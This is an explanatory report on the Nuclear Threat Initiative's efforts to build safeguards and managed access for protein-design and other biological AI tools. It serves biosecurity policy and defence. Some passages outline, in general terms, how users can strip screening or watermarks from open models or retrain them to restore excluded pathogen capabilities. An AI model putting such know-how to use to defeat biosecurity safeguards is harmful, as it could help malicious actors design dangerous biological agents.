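# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on safeguards and managed access for AI biodesign tools

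## The problem NTI took up and the 2024 commitments of protein designers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit security organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear, biological and emerging-technology threats. Its biological programme, NTI | bio, works with governments, companies and universities to prevent catastrophic biological events. The programme already had projects on DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies selling made-to-order DNA run on the sequence and the customer. In 2023 it also began working on the risks of AI tools that predict or design biology. NTI wants to keep these tools from people who would use them to cause harm, while keeping them available to scientists.

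### What a biological AI tool does

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that produces predictions, insights or designs. Protein design is the most mature use of these tools. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do, such as bind to a particular molecule. The number of possible chains is vast. Before AI, designers mostly relied on directed evolution, in which they mutated a natural protein close to the one they wanted into many variants, kept the best and repeated the process. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* that this method explores only a small neighbourhood around the starting protein and so probably misses the best design.

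Generative tools such as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN can propose entirely new protein sequences with a desired structure, stability or ability to bind. Researchers still have to make the candidates in a laboratory and test which ones work. Experts told Carter and colleagues in 2023 that 20 to 50 percent of designs succeeded in the tasks where design worked best. Predicting what a protein will do from its sequence was much harder than predicting its shape, and designing whole genomes or organisms was even further off.

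Some of these tools do not produce designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. NTI has broadened its terms to include such tools. Its 2023 definition of a "biodesign tool" covered models that produce designs, its 2024 definition added predictions and insight, and by 2026 NTI was writing about "biological AI tools".

A chatbot runs on a large language model trained on ordinary text, and anyone can type a question into it. A protein design tool may require its user to specify where particular atoms sit in a structure, and it returns a sequence or a shape without explanation. Carter and colleagues, borrowing a scheme from the researcher Jonas Sandbrink, argued that these differences lead to different security risks. Chatbots might increase the number of people able to cause harm with biology, while biodesign tools, which mostly serve specialists,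 might increase the maximum harm a biological agent could do. Carter and colleagues also expected the two to merge, with a chatbot passing a user's plain-language request to a design tool.

Much of the later argument depends on which parts of a tool its developer releases: the program code, the training data (the examples the model learned from) or the weights (the numbers it learned). Anyone with the code and the weights can run the trained model on their own machines, change it or train it further. With an API (application programming interface), users send requests and get results back, while the code, data and weights stay with the host. The host can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. A developer who has published everything can do none of these things, and in 2023 most protein design tools were open source.

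### What NTI feared, and how sure it was

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) separates near-term from long-term concerns. In the near term, a malicious user might produce harmful biological parts that DNA synthesis screening and other controls fail to catch, or identify variants of a pathogen that resist vaccines and treatments. In the long term, more advanced tools could supply designs for pathogens more virulent or transmissible than any likely to arise in nature. If developers built these capabilities into general AI systems, many more people could use them, and with less expertise.

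NTI acknowledged that it did not know how likely such misuse was. In 2023 it called the risks "new and poorly understood", and a year later it described uncertainty about risk as a key theme of the whole project. It did not clearly understand what misuse the tools allow, which actors could use them effectively, or how easily anyone could turn a design into a physical product. That last step involves materials, a laboratory, training and a lot of testing, and AI supplied little of it at the time.

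The case for guardrails was therefore precautionary and rested on interviews with more than 30 experts for the 2023 report and more than 20 for the 2024 one. The 2023 interviewees disagreed about how large the risk was and which kind of tool posed most of it, and neither report presents a consensus. This is a reasonable basis for starting research on safeguards but a much weaker one for telling developers to close their tools.

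### From a report to a forum

The 2023 report by Carter and colleagues ended with six recommendations: an international "AI-Bio Forum", faster-moving national governance, wide adoption of guardrails already shown to work, research on other promising guardrails, stronger controls at the point where digital designs become physical, and AI tools for pandemic preparedness. NTI itself then began work on the forum and the research. It held the forum's first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 participants, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US.

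NTI's research plan, *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities*, followed in May 2024. It goes through the life of a model from data collection to release and lists possible guardrails, open questions and current work at each stage. For large language models it names companies, institutes and published methods, but for biodesign tools the entry under current activities is "No coordinated effort" for training data, training methods and built-in safeguards.

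Basic questions remain open. If only legitimate users should have certain data, who counts as legitimate, and who decides? Does leaving pathogen data out of training stop a model from recreating pathogenic functions, and does it impair the model's performance on ordinary tasks? When a user's input is a set of atomic positions, what in it could reveal intent? Controlling computing power, a common proposal for large models, also looked doubtful because biological models are often much smaller. Reflecting this difference, the US executive order then in force required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations but set the threshold for models trained on biological data a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

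In early June 2024, more than 25 experts discussed the agenda in Cambridge, England, at a meeting of NTI's Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative. According to NTI, they also supported the forum and worked out pilot projects for safeguarding biodesign tools, which contributed to the guardrails report that November.

The forum now goes by the name AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page gives it three aims:

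- to develop a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks associated with AI;
- to support tools and practices that protect beneficial uses while guarding against those risks;
- to promote national and global governance.

Technical working groups do the detailed work. The group on guardrails for biodesign tools met online on 25 September 2024, and a second, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, met on 17 October. Teran, writing for NTI, reported two main results from the September meeting. First, a project had begun on standards for recording how a design was made, so that DNA providers could better judge what a customer intends. Second, screening would have to go beyond similarity to known pathogen and toxin sequences and consider a protein's structure or predicted function, which needed further research. NTI has since added a group on evaluation practice with Concordia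 AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

In July 2025 more than 35 experts joined the forum in a public warning, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They expected AI to lower the barriers to causing harm with biology, raise the level of harm possible and weaken existing defences. The first two points restate the 2023 scheme without dividing them between chatbots and design tools. The signatories also gave new weight to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a scientific project on their own and were starting to operate laboratory equipment. The statement was bolder about timing than NTI's earlier papers, warning that without sufficient guardrails the design of pathogens more dangerous than natural ones "could be feasible within the next few years".

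The statement calls for "governance mechanisms" and "technical guardrails" but does not specify them. NTI made its own requests, which the signatories did not sign up to, in a separate announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI asked governments and private funders to pay for guardrail research, life science funders to consider biosecurity when they award money, and governments to promote best practices through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

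### What the protein designers promised

The people who build these tools had meanwhile produced their own document. On 25 October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design, a leading laboratory at the University of Washington, held a summit in Seattle on the responsible use of AI in its field. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire that the summit was modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for recombinant DNA. In *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023), the institute promised to join a community effort to write voluntary guidelines.

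Ten people drafted the text. Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues (2024) published it on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. (The suggested citation on the statement's website misprints the year as 2023.) The statement names as its values safety, security, equity, international collaboration, openness, responsibility and research for the benefit of society. Signatories then make ten voluntary commitments:

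1. To do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse.
2. To support preparation for, and response to, disease outbreaks and other emergencies.
3. To buy synthetic DNA only from providers that demonstrate industry-standard biosecurity screening.
4. To help improve that screening, for example by building better detection tools or joining secure exercises that look for gaps.
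5. To keep evaluating their own protein design software, and to identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks.
6. To help improve the methods of evaluation.
7. To review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings.
8. To report concerning research practices, such as an intent to use protein design for harm.
9. To communicate the benefits and risks of their research, for example when they publish new software.
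10. To revise the commitments as needed and share them with new members of the field.

The promise about buying DNA is the most concrete of the ten. A laboratory can keep it from the day it signs, and the drafters suggest enforcing it through a shared list of compliant manufacturers or a rule that journals publish only work done with screened DNA. They reason that a protein designed on a computer harms nobody until somebody makes it, so the DNA order is the natural checkpoint. But the buyers bound by the promise were the least worrying to begin with. The promise can reward careful suppliers, but it does nothing about an outsider who orders elsewhere. It also doesn't help if screening fails to recognise a new design, which is NTI's near-term concern. Much therefore depends on the fourth commitment, whose promise of "support" could mean almost anything.

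The fifth commitment is more demanding but less clearly defined. Developers should evaluate a system before release, resolve any meaningful risks they find, and limit release if they cannot. Openness is still the default. Signatories believe that the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks", and they restrict access only for systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". Experts in the relevant science are to judge these risks against those that already exist, considering the weights, training data and methods as well as the model. The text also warns against overstating risks as an excuse to limit open science.

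The commitments don't specify how large a risk must be to count as meaningful, who outside the laboratory should check, or what limited release looks like in practice. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. NTI's 2024 paper starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that managed access (different degrees of access for different users) will be necessary because users can remove the guardrails from a fully open tool. Both positions are defensible, but without an agreed way to measure the risk, a rule that applies only once a risk has been identified will rarely restrict anything.

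The organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments, and a signature did not mean that the signer's institution endorsed them. "Implementation is the next and most important step," Haydon told GeekWire.

Support grew quickly. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) counted more than 90 researchers on launch day, and GeekWire soon reported more than 100. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* later gave 154 scientists from 28 countries, though two people it names, Yann LeCun and Raj Panjabi, are on a separate list of supporters that is open to anyone. By autumn 2024 there were 175 signatories, all active developers or heads of research groups, and 45 supporters. On 24 April 2025 there were 186 signatories. No Google DeepMind researchers signed at first, but two are on the 2025 list.

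### How close NTI was to the statement

NTI did not write the commitments. It is unclear whether its staff attended the Seattle summit, because the institute describes the participants mostly by category. It mentions the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy but names nobody from NTI.

Even so, the people behind the commitments and NTI's work overlap a great deal. Sarah Carter, an independent consultant and the lead author of NTI's 2023 and 2024 reports, was one of the ten drafters. Jaime Yassif, who heads NTI | bio, is on the list of supporters. Four more drafters (Samuel Curtis, Claire Qureshi, Nicholas Randolph and Lynda Stuart) took part in NTI's guardrails project. Qureshi runs Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the guardrails report, and sits on the AIxBio Global Forum with another drafter, Andrew Hebbeler of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Agreement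 between NTI and the protein designers is therefore often agreement among the same small group of people.

In their 2024 report, Carter and colleagues praised statements like this one for building awareness and norms among developers, many of whom had given biosecurity little thought. They added that the implementation details "still need to be developed". NTI's guidance on safeguards and access is partly an attempt to supply those details.

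The protein designers held their own workshop in Washington on 10 January 2025, with Sentinel Bio again among the partners. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes four sessions attended by scientists, policymakers and industry experts, including one on strategies for carrying out the commitments. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) followed in June with recommended actions, and five of its twelve authors had also drafted the 2024 text. The recommendations fall under three headings: DNA synthesis screening that holds up against AI-generated designs, an assessment of the risks and benefits of particular design capabilities, and standing forums for scientists and policy practitioners. Managed access to the tools themselves is not one of the headings.

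## Choosing safeguards to build into a tool

In the 2024 commitments, protein designers promised to address meaningful risks in their software but did not say how. That November, Carter and colleagues published an NTI report on guardrails that developers could use. They used "guardrail" to mean a measure attached to the model itself, at any point from conception to release.

The authors took the first findings from their expert interviews to a workshop in the summer of 2024. Participants in the project included staff from Google DeepMind, the protein design companies Cradle and Arzeda, and Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. The experts shaped the findings, but the recommendations are the authors' own. Most of the discussion concerns protein design tools, and it is an open question how well each measure would suit other tools.

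### Leaving pathogen data out of training

The earliest safeguard is to leave some data out of training. If a developer removes pathogen genomes from a large collection of genomes, the trained model may do worse on tasks that involve pathogens. This approach is appealing because nobody has to judge individual users or requests.

Many of the experts doubted that leaving pathogen data out of a tool's training set would work. Developers build design tools to do well on new problems, so a model that has learned the general patterns of biology may fill in the missing information, most accurately where a pathogen resembles a harmless organism. Interviewees also worried that a smaller training set would make a tool worse at other tasks.

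Evo is the main example of a developer excluding data as a safeguard. The Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company Together AI built this model to make predictions about DNA, RNA and proteins. They trained it on many kinds of public data but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals, plants and fungi. Evo still did well on a range of tasks, including many that went beyond its training data, so a developer can exclude data and still have a useful model. But when Carter and colleagues wrote, researchers had not tested how well Evo handled prediction tasks on the excluded viruses, so it was unclear whether the exclusion had achieved its purpose. Carter and colleagues also note that users have since trained Evo further on a virus that infects humans.

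The developers of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, ran a more direct test. They removed broad groups of protein folds and architectures (the overall patterns in which protein chains are arranged) from the training data, retrained the model and measured how well it predicted the missing shapes. The removal had only a limited effect. This is good evidence that a model can fill large gaps in its training data when predicting protein shapes, but it might predict a protein's shape correctly and still fail to predict its function.

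Carter and colleagues proposed a pilot project to test the exclusion of virus and toxin data from the training of design tools. A developer would train the same tool with and without the data, then compare its ordinary performance and the accuracy of its harmful outputs. Many experts expected the project to fail and to repeat earlier work, but Carter and colleagues thought there was enough uncertainty to justify a study. The results could be hazardous, since they might draw attention to the misuse of tools that people regard as benign. At least one interviewee wanted such work done only in private or classified settings, which would prevent most developers from seeing the evidence for a safeguard they are supposed to adopt.

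### Training a model to avoid certain outputs

A developer can also keep the data and change how the model learns to use it. In adversarial training, the model learns to produce good designs for harmless inputs and either no output or nonsense for risky ones. In selective prediction, a separate part of the model uses examples of unwanted outputs to determine when to abstain.

Carter and colleagues thought these methods might work better than leaving data out of training. All proteins, including dangerous ones, fold by similar rules, and a model can learn those rules from harmless examples. A developer who can identify the structures associated with harmful functions can train the model to avoid them directly.

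The difficulty is defining what counts as harmful. Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude partly on written principles, an approach it calls Constitutional AI. A protein model that takes in atomic positions cannot process written principles, so someone would have to specify which sequences, structures or functions are harmful. No resource that did this existed in 2024. Experts did not agree on what it should contain, and publishing it might help someone cause harm.

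Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Call for Built-in Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools*, were more hopeful. Their recommendations included "unlearning", in which a developer removes a particular capability from a trained model and tries to preserve the useful ones. But they also called the necessary technologies "largely conceptual and under-developed" and warned that built-in safeguards could raise costs and reduce performance. Oddly, NTI's 2024 list of pilot projects omits these training methods but includes a project on data exclusion, which the authors thought less promising.

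### Screening inputs and outputs

Screening checks a tool's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Software compares them with a database of sequences, structures or functions from pathogens. If something matches, the tool withholds the result or flags it for review.

DNA companies already screen their orders in a similar way, so developers could build on existing methods. Carter and colleagues suggested using the databases behind the Common Mechanism, a DNA screening tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. The US government was also working out which sequences DNA companies should flag. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the US standards institute's work on better screening standards and on risks from design tools in particular.

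The first of two obstacles is scientific. Function is hard to predict from sequence, so a screen may not recognise a new design that works like a known toxin. Carter and colleagues suggested an easier intermediate step, screening for families of sequences that perform the same harmful function.

The other obstacle is sharing the database that designs are screened against. Many companies and university laboratories build design tools, and screening can become standard only if they all have access to the database. But a list of dangerous structures and functions is also useful to people who want to cause harm, and the more it improves on known sequences, the less safe it is to share. A developer who hosts a tool could run the check without handing out the list, but this does not help with software that people download.

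Carter and colleagues proposed a pilot in three parts:

- a meeting between people who build protein design tools and people who build DNA screening tools;
- a working screen for a design tool, with experts testing how easily users could get around it;
- a trial at a company that designs proteins for clients.

The commercial trial is the most interesting of these because such a company has strong financial reasons to fill every order. It might switch off a screen that raises too many false alarms, even if researchers in a laboratory would tolerate them.

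### Recording how a design was made

A DNA company that receives an unfamiliar sequence has only the sequence to judge by. According to NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*, it must either question the customer, which can be slow and expensive, or fill the order without knowing the context. The design tool has information about what the user was trying to do, and design metadata would pass some of it to the company. Experts in the 2024 project broadly supported this option but did not broadly support data exclusion.

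NTI developed it into a pilot with Lattice Automation, a software company whose president, Douglas Densmore, had taken part in the 2024 project. NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) sets out a standard format for the record and comes with open-source software. The record lists each operation on a design in order, such as an insertion, a deletion or a biosecurity check, along with the user, time, tool and resulting change. It can also include the design's intended use.

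The record reaches the DNA company as follows:

1. The design tool adds an entry whenever the user changes the design. It also updates a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that changes when the contents do.
2. The user exports the design and the record as separate files. The tool encrypts or digitally signs the record to protect it from tampering.
3. The user sends the design to the DNA company in the usual way. If the company needs more information, the user sends the record too.
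4. The company decrypts the record or verifies its signature, then calculates a checksum from the design. If this differs from the checksum in the record, the company rejects the record.
5. The company uses the recorded changes to reconstruct earlier versions of the design and decides whether to accept the order.

Keeping the files separate lets tools and DNA companies continue using their existing ordering systems. It also gives trade secrets some protection, because a record can show that the user deleted ten letters without including the letters themselves. But the DNA company then cannot reconstruct the version that contained them, which weakens its review.

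If one program saved a sequence in capital letters and another saved it in small letters, the checksums would differ even though the sequence is the same. Everyone who uses the standard must therefore calculate the checksum in the same way, and agree on how to encrypt the record and describe changes.

Interpreting the design history is harder for the company than matching the record to the design. NTI gives examples of rules that software could apply, such as a limit on the number of edits, a required order of operations or a check for a particular user. It leaves the actual rules to be set for each tool. The examples show that a computer can process the record, but not which histories should concern a company.

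The proposal includes a harmless case that shows how hard this could be. A postdoctoral researcher builds a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from a sequence downloaded from the repository Addgene and others copied from another laboratory's PDF. The researcher modifies it for 18 months and leaves. A graduate student inherits the project, renames all the plasmids and makes many variants. The variants are too large for a DNA company to make in one piece, so the student divides them into fragments for later assembly. Some fragments are difficult to manufacture, so a colleague changes their DNA without changing the protein it encodes. The student then orders the fragments.

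With the record, the DNA company could trace the fragments back to the original plasmid and see why each person changed them. The laboratory would also still have the history after the postdoc left. But this innocent project involves several users, new names and a long series of edits, so a crude rule that flagged any of these would raise a false alarm. The sequences from the PDF also come with no history.

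NTI assumes throughout that the software that creates or decodes the record "is not compromised", which is a large assumption. A signature can show that a record has not changed since the tool signed it, but a compromised tool could sign a false record. A company that runs a design tool on its own servers can control the software, but the developer of an open-source tool cannot control copies on other people's machines.

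The exchange is also voluntary. A customer with a good record might get DNA faster, while one without a record would be treated as every customer is today. At first, the exchange would probably help companies clear honest customers more quickly, leaving more time to check the others. This benefit depends on companies doing checks at all. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new federal policy applies to federally funded science and leaves a gap elsewhere.

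NTI listed 11 measures of success, including a test in which experts try to defeat the system and a requirement that it cause no more screening errors than current methods. It planned to evaluate them with partners such as Cradle, the biodesign company Asimov and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of DNA companies. The proposal reports no results from these tests and names no design tool or DNA company that has adopted the exchange. More than a year later, in September 2026, NTI described a "Biodesign Metadata Security Standard" that it was still developing with Lattice. This appears to be the same project under a new name.

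### Putting a watermark in the design

Unlike a metadata record, which can become separated from a design, a watermark is part of the design itself. It is a pattern that does not affect how the protein works but that the right software can detect. Researchers had developed several versions by 2025. Wang and colleagues describe FoldMark, which can put an identifying code of up to 32 bits into the output of protein models. *Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, 2025) presents watermarks for DNA models that carry over from the DNA to the protein it encodes.

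Google DeepMind announced the most prominent version on 30 September 2026. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of watermarking methods for synthetic biology. For proteins, the method slightly biases the choice of amino acids so that the sequence contains a detectable pattern. A DNA company with the right key could check for the pattern and compare the result with what the customer said about the order.

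Changing amino acids to add a watermark could damage the protein. DeepMind tested this in the laboratory with binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* that watermarked designs matched unmarked ones on three targets in the share of designs that worked, how strongly they bound and how varied their sequences were. This is encouraging for binders, but enzymes and other proteins may be less tolerant of small changes.

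SynthID Bio watermarks predicted structures differently, by slightly shifting the positions of atoms. According to 凤凰网's *生物安全领域里程碑* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, DeepMind fine-tuned a small part of AlphaFold 3 so that its weights produce the watermark no matter who runs the model. The main use here is scientific record-keeping. The watermark could help public databases label predicted structures correctly and make researchers less likely to mistake them for experimental results.

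NTI welcomed the work on the day of the announcement. In NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Greg Butchello and Hayley Severance acknowledge that a watermark alone does not prevent deliberate misuse. They propose adding it to tools that already have other safeguards, so that a DNA company can treat it as a sign that a sequence is probably safe. They also suggest linking it to the metadata standard and to customer checks.

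This makes the watermark a kind of certificate of origin, and its value depends on the tool that made the design. If that tool's other safeguards are poor, the watermark shows only that the design came from a poorly protected tool. A missing watermark means even less, because natural sequences and designs from most other tools will not have one. In Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*, Roy Sleator, a biologist at Munster Technological University who did not work on SynthID Bio, said it could help trace designs and flag engineered proteins for extra checks. Other experts warned that the AI technologies that add watermarks can also remove them.

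### Why NTI also wanted managed access

Most of the safeguards above may not work once a tool is released fully openly, which is the same weakness that led NTI to managed access. Users can remove a screening step or a metadata record, sometimes with very little effort, and they can retrain a model to restore what its developer tried to keep out.

Carter and colleagues considered ways to protect an open model. A developer could make the design function and the guardrail depend on each other, so that removing one would break the other. They thought this would take considerable skill to undo, which might stop individual users from removing the guardrail. Cryptographic signatures could show that someone had used a tool with its guardrails intact. AlphaFold 3's built-in watermark is a step toward such protections, but it identifies the model's output and does not restrict what the model will produce.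 Carter and colleagues thought all these methods needed more research and testing.

Hosting a tool is more dependable. The host can run screening as a separate program that users cannot alter, even if they can adapt the model to their own work. But this protection lasts only while the host controls the full model, so it matters a great deal who gets a copy of it rather than just its results.

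## Deciding who may use a tool

A developer who hosts a tool still has to decide who may download the model, who may only send it requests and who may do neither. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI published in January, proposed a procedure for these decisions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative began work on its managed access framework by interviewing people in six organisations or groups that had set up, or considered setting up, such access to biological tools and data. It then interviewed 15 experts about an early version, circulated a full draft and collected comments at an online workshop on 24 September 2025.

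The framework has two principles. Restrictions should rise with a tool's risk, so that low-risk tools have few or none. They should also balance security with equity, so that anyone with a legitimate use can get access, including people in unusual circumstances. A developer sets a risk level, chooses a form of release, checks the users, and relies on licences and monitoring after that. Carter and Butchello expect the details of each step to change with experience and call their guidance "not prescriptive".

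Biologists are already used to some restrictions. GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 through a server, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Such rules often protect privacy or commercial interests, while the framework bases them on biosecurity risk.

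In one of NTI's examples, a developer has trained a model on genomes of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists often use as a vector to carry genes into a patient's cells. The model designs variants that can evade existing immunity, which could help patients whose immune systems would otherwise attack the therapy. Suppose a university group and a small company with no publications both ask to use it.

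### Setting the risk level

A full risk assessment considers what a tool can do and how likely somebody is to cause harm with it. Judging that likelihood requires knowing how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one. Few developers know this, so Carter and Butchello offer a shortcut. The developer compares the tool with a list of misuse scenarios, considers three risk factors and looks at an example for each level.

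The scenarios cover eight categories of tool. Four are for designing viral vectors, proteins, small biomolecules and genomes. Two are for predicting a pathogen's properties or its interactions with a host. The other two are for immune system modelling and vaccine design, and for designing, simulating and automating experiments. The scenarios are broad. A protein engineering tool, for example, might help someone make a toxin more harmful. The gene-therapy model falls under viral vector design, where the concern is improving viruses with "significant weaponization or harm potential".

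Carter and Butchello adapted these categories from the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe released in September 2025. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe outlined the method in a webinar, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026):

1. The researchers defined the eight categories.
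2. They searched for tools and found 1,131.
3. They cut these to 57 leading tools.
4. They mapped the field, including when and where developers had released the tools.
5. They assessed the 57 for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.
6. They gave each of the 57 a composite score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 61.5 percent of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

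That figure is striking but a little circular, because availability counted towards the score and so made an open tool more likely to be rated red. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report a more informative finding from the index, that there was no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers were not generally placing tighter restrictions on the more worrying tools. Of the 57 tools, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Chan and colleagues think that developers often choose open release by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

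A developer cannot copy a grade from the index, because the grade depends partly on how available the tool is, which is what the developer is trying to decide. The index doesn't name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, so nobody can look up a similar one. The index is also not an independent check on NTI's framework, since Zakaria and Toby Webster, the index's first-named author, contributed to the framework.

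After the misuse scenarios, the developer considers three factors that can raise the level:

- **New experimental data.** Data on pathogens are scarce, so a model trained or tested on new laboratory results may be able to do things that other models cannot. Large amounts of new pathogen data, or repeated rounds of experiment and retraining, might justify a high level.
- **Novel designs.** The concern is greater if a model can design working molecules very different from natural ones, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work.
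- **Generality.** A model may deserve a higher level if it works across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

Carter and Butchello give one example for each level:

- **Level 1, very low:** a model trained on protein sequences and structures that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules.
- **Level 2, low:** a biological foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on large amounts of diverse protein or genome data. It generalises across many domains of life, but nobody has validated it experimentally.
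- **Level 3, medium:** the gene-therapy model, which is unlikely to work for other viruses.
- **Level 4, high:** a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on how different variants function.

The level 2 example is odd because generality is supposed to raise a tool's level, yet a highly general model ranks below one that probably works for a single kind of virus. Perhaps the developer is meant to start from the tool's capabilities and use the factors only to adjust the level. If so, the ranking fits current performance fairly well. NTI reported in a spring 2026 survey of the field that foundation models still struggled to generalise, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations, and that purpose-built tools did better on specific tasks.

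But a lack of validation only means that nobody has checked. If later experiments show that a level 2 model is more capable than its developer thought, the developer can raise the level but cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. Users can also train a downloaded model further, as they did with Evo. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which such training gave its successor, Evo 2, a modest ability at a task of concern involving a human virus. A cautious developer would therefore grade a foundation model partly on what further training could add, at least before releasing the weights, but NTI does not mention this in its example.

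A more general weakness is that developers choose the level for their own tools. The framework has no outside assessor and no threshold between levels 2 and 3, only factors that "may warrant" a higher level. A developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a low level. Two developers could also grade similar models differently, and if one releases its model openly, the other's checks achieve much less.

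The shortcut can also produce levels that are too high. *Virologist Opinions* (2025) warns that theoretical potential for misuse, taken alone, may overestimate risk. The criticism is fair, because the method largely leaves out how likely anyone is to succeed.

Evidence from testing would help with both problems. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should test models before deployment and concentrate on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. RAND is planning a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics its developer enters. This could make grades more consistent, but it is still a self-assessment, and RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established best practices exist for assigning levels. They want funders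 to pay for public rubrics vetted by biosecurity experts.

### Choosing between a download and an API

The developer next decides what to release. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new modelling technique. If the developer also releases the training data, a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

A developer can therefore sometimes limit access by withholding the data, or by releasing code and data for a model that few people can afford to train. NTI has observed that biological data are increasingly proprietary, so withholding data may become more common. Many leading tools are currently either fully open or entirely private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) mentions the open-source release of RFdiffusion3, while Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models.

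Carter and Butchello propose the following rules for cases in between:

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights), with limits on sharing | API, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

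From level 2 upwards, using a tool through an API requires the same checks as downloading a tool one level lower. The checks are lighter for API users because the host keeps control of the tool. At level 3, our two applicants need only be identifiable and legitimate to use the gene-therapy model through an API, but to download it they also need a reason.

Carter and Butchello argue that an API can serve equity as well as security. A free download is of little use to a scientist who lacks the computers or expertise to run it. An API can provide both the computing power and a simpler interface, and some APIs let users adapt a model with their own data without receiving the weights. This is a good argument for people who want results from a tool, but a weaker one for those who need to inspect the model or reproduce a published result. Carter and Butchello say hosts should accept peer review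 and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for fuller access whenever possible.

Level 2 seems too lenient in letting anyone use a tool through an API without a check. A few interviewees told Carter and Butchello that hosting a tool could help keep out chatbots and other automated users, but only if combined with basic checks on who the user is. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents built on large language models. The agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise that a malicious user needs. The results do not show that the agents could produce a dangerous design, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of that. Still, registering with an email address is a small burden, so it seems reasonable to require it at level 2 even for API access.

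### Checking the user

The checks accumulate from level to level. For a full download, Carter and Butchello suggest these:

- **Level 1:** no checks.
- **Level 2:** an automated check of the user's email address or phone number, and a check that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in these tools. Evidence could be an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the host can look at its website.
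- **Level 3:** stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government identification, and evidence that the user is part of the scientific community. This could be publications, conference participation, an ORCID (a researcher's identification number) or a company's publicly stated mission. The host also checks that the user has completed training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
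- **Level 4:** evidence of a specific project, such as grant documents, institutional oversight or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans.

These checks resemble those DNA companies run on their customers. Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those for a DNA order that matches a pathogen or toxin, for which the company often asks for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks by arguing that a tool supplies only information, while a DNA company supplies material. They add that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight, but do not specify what kind.

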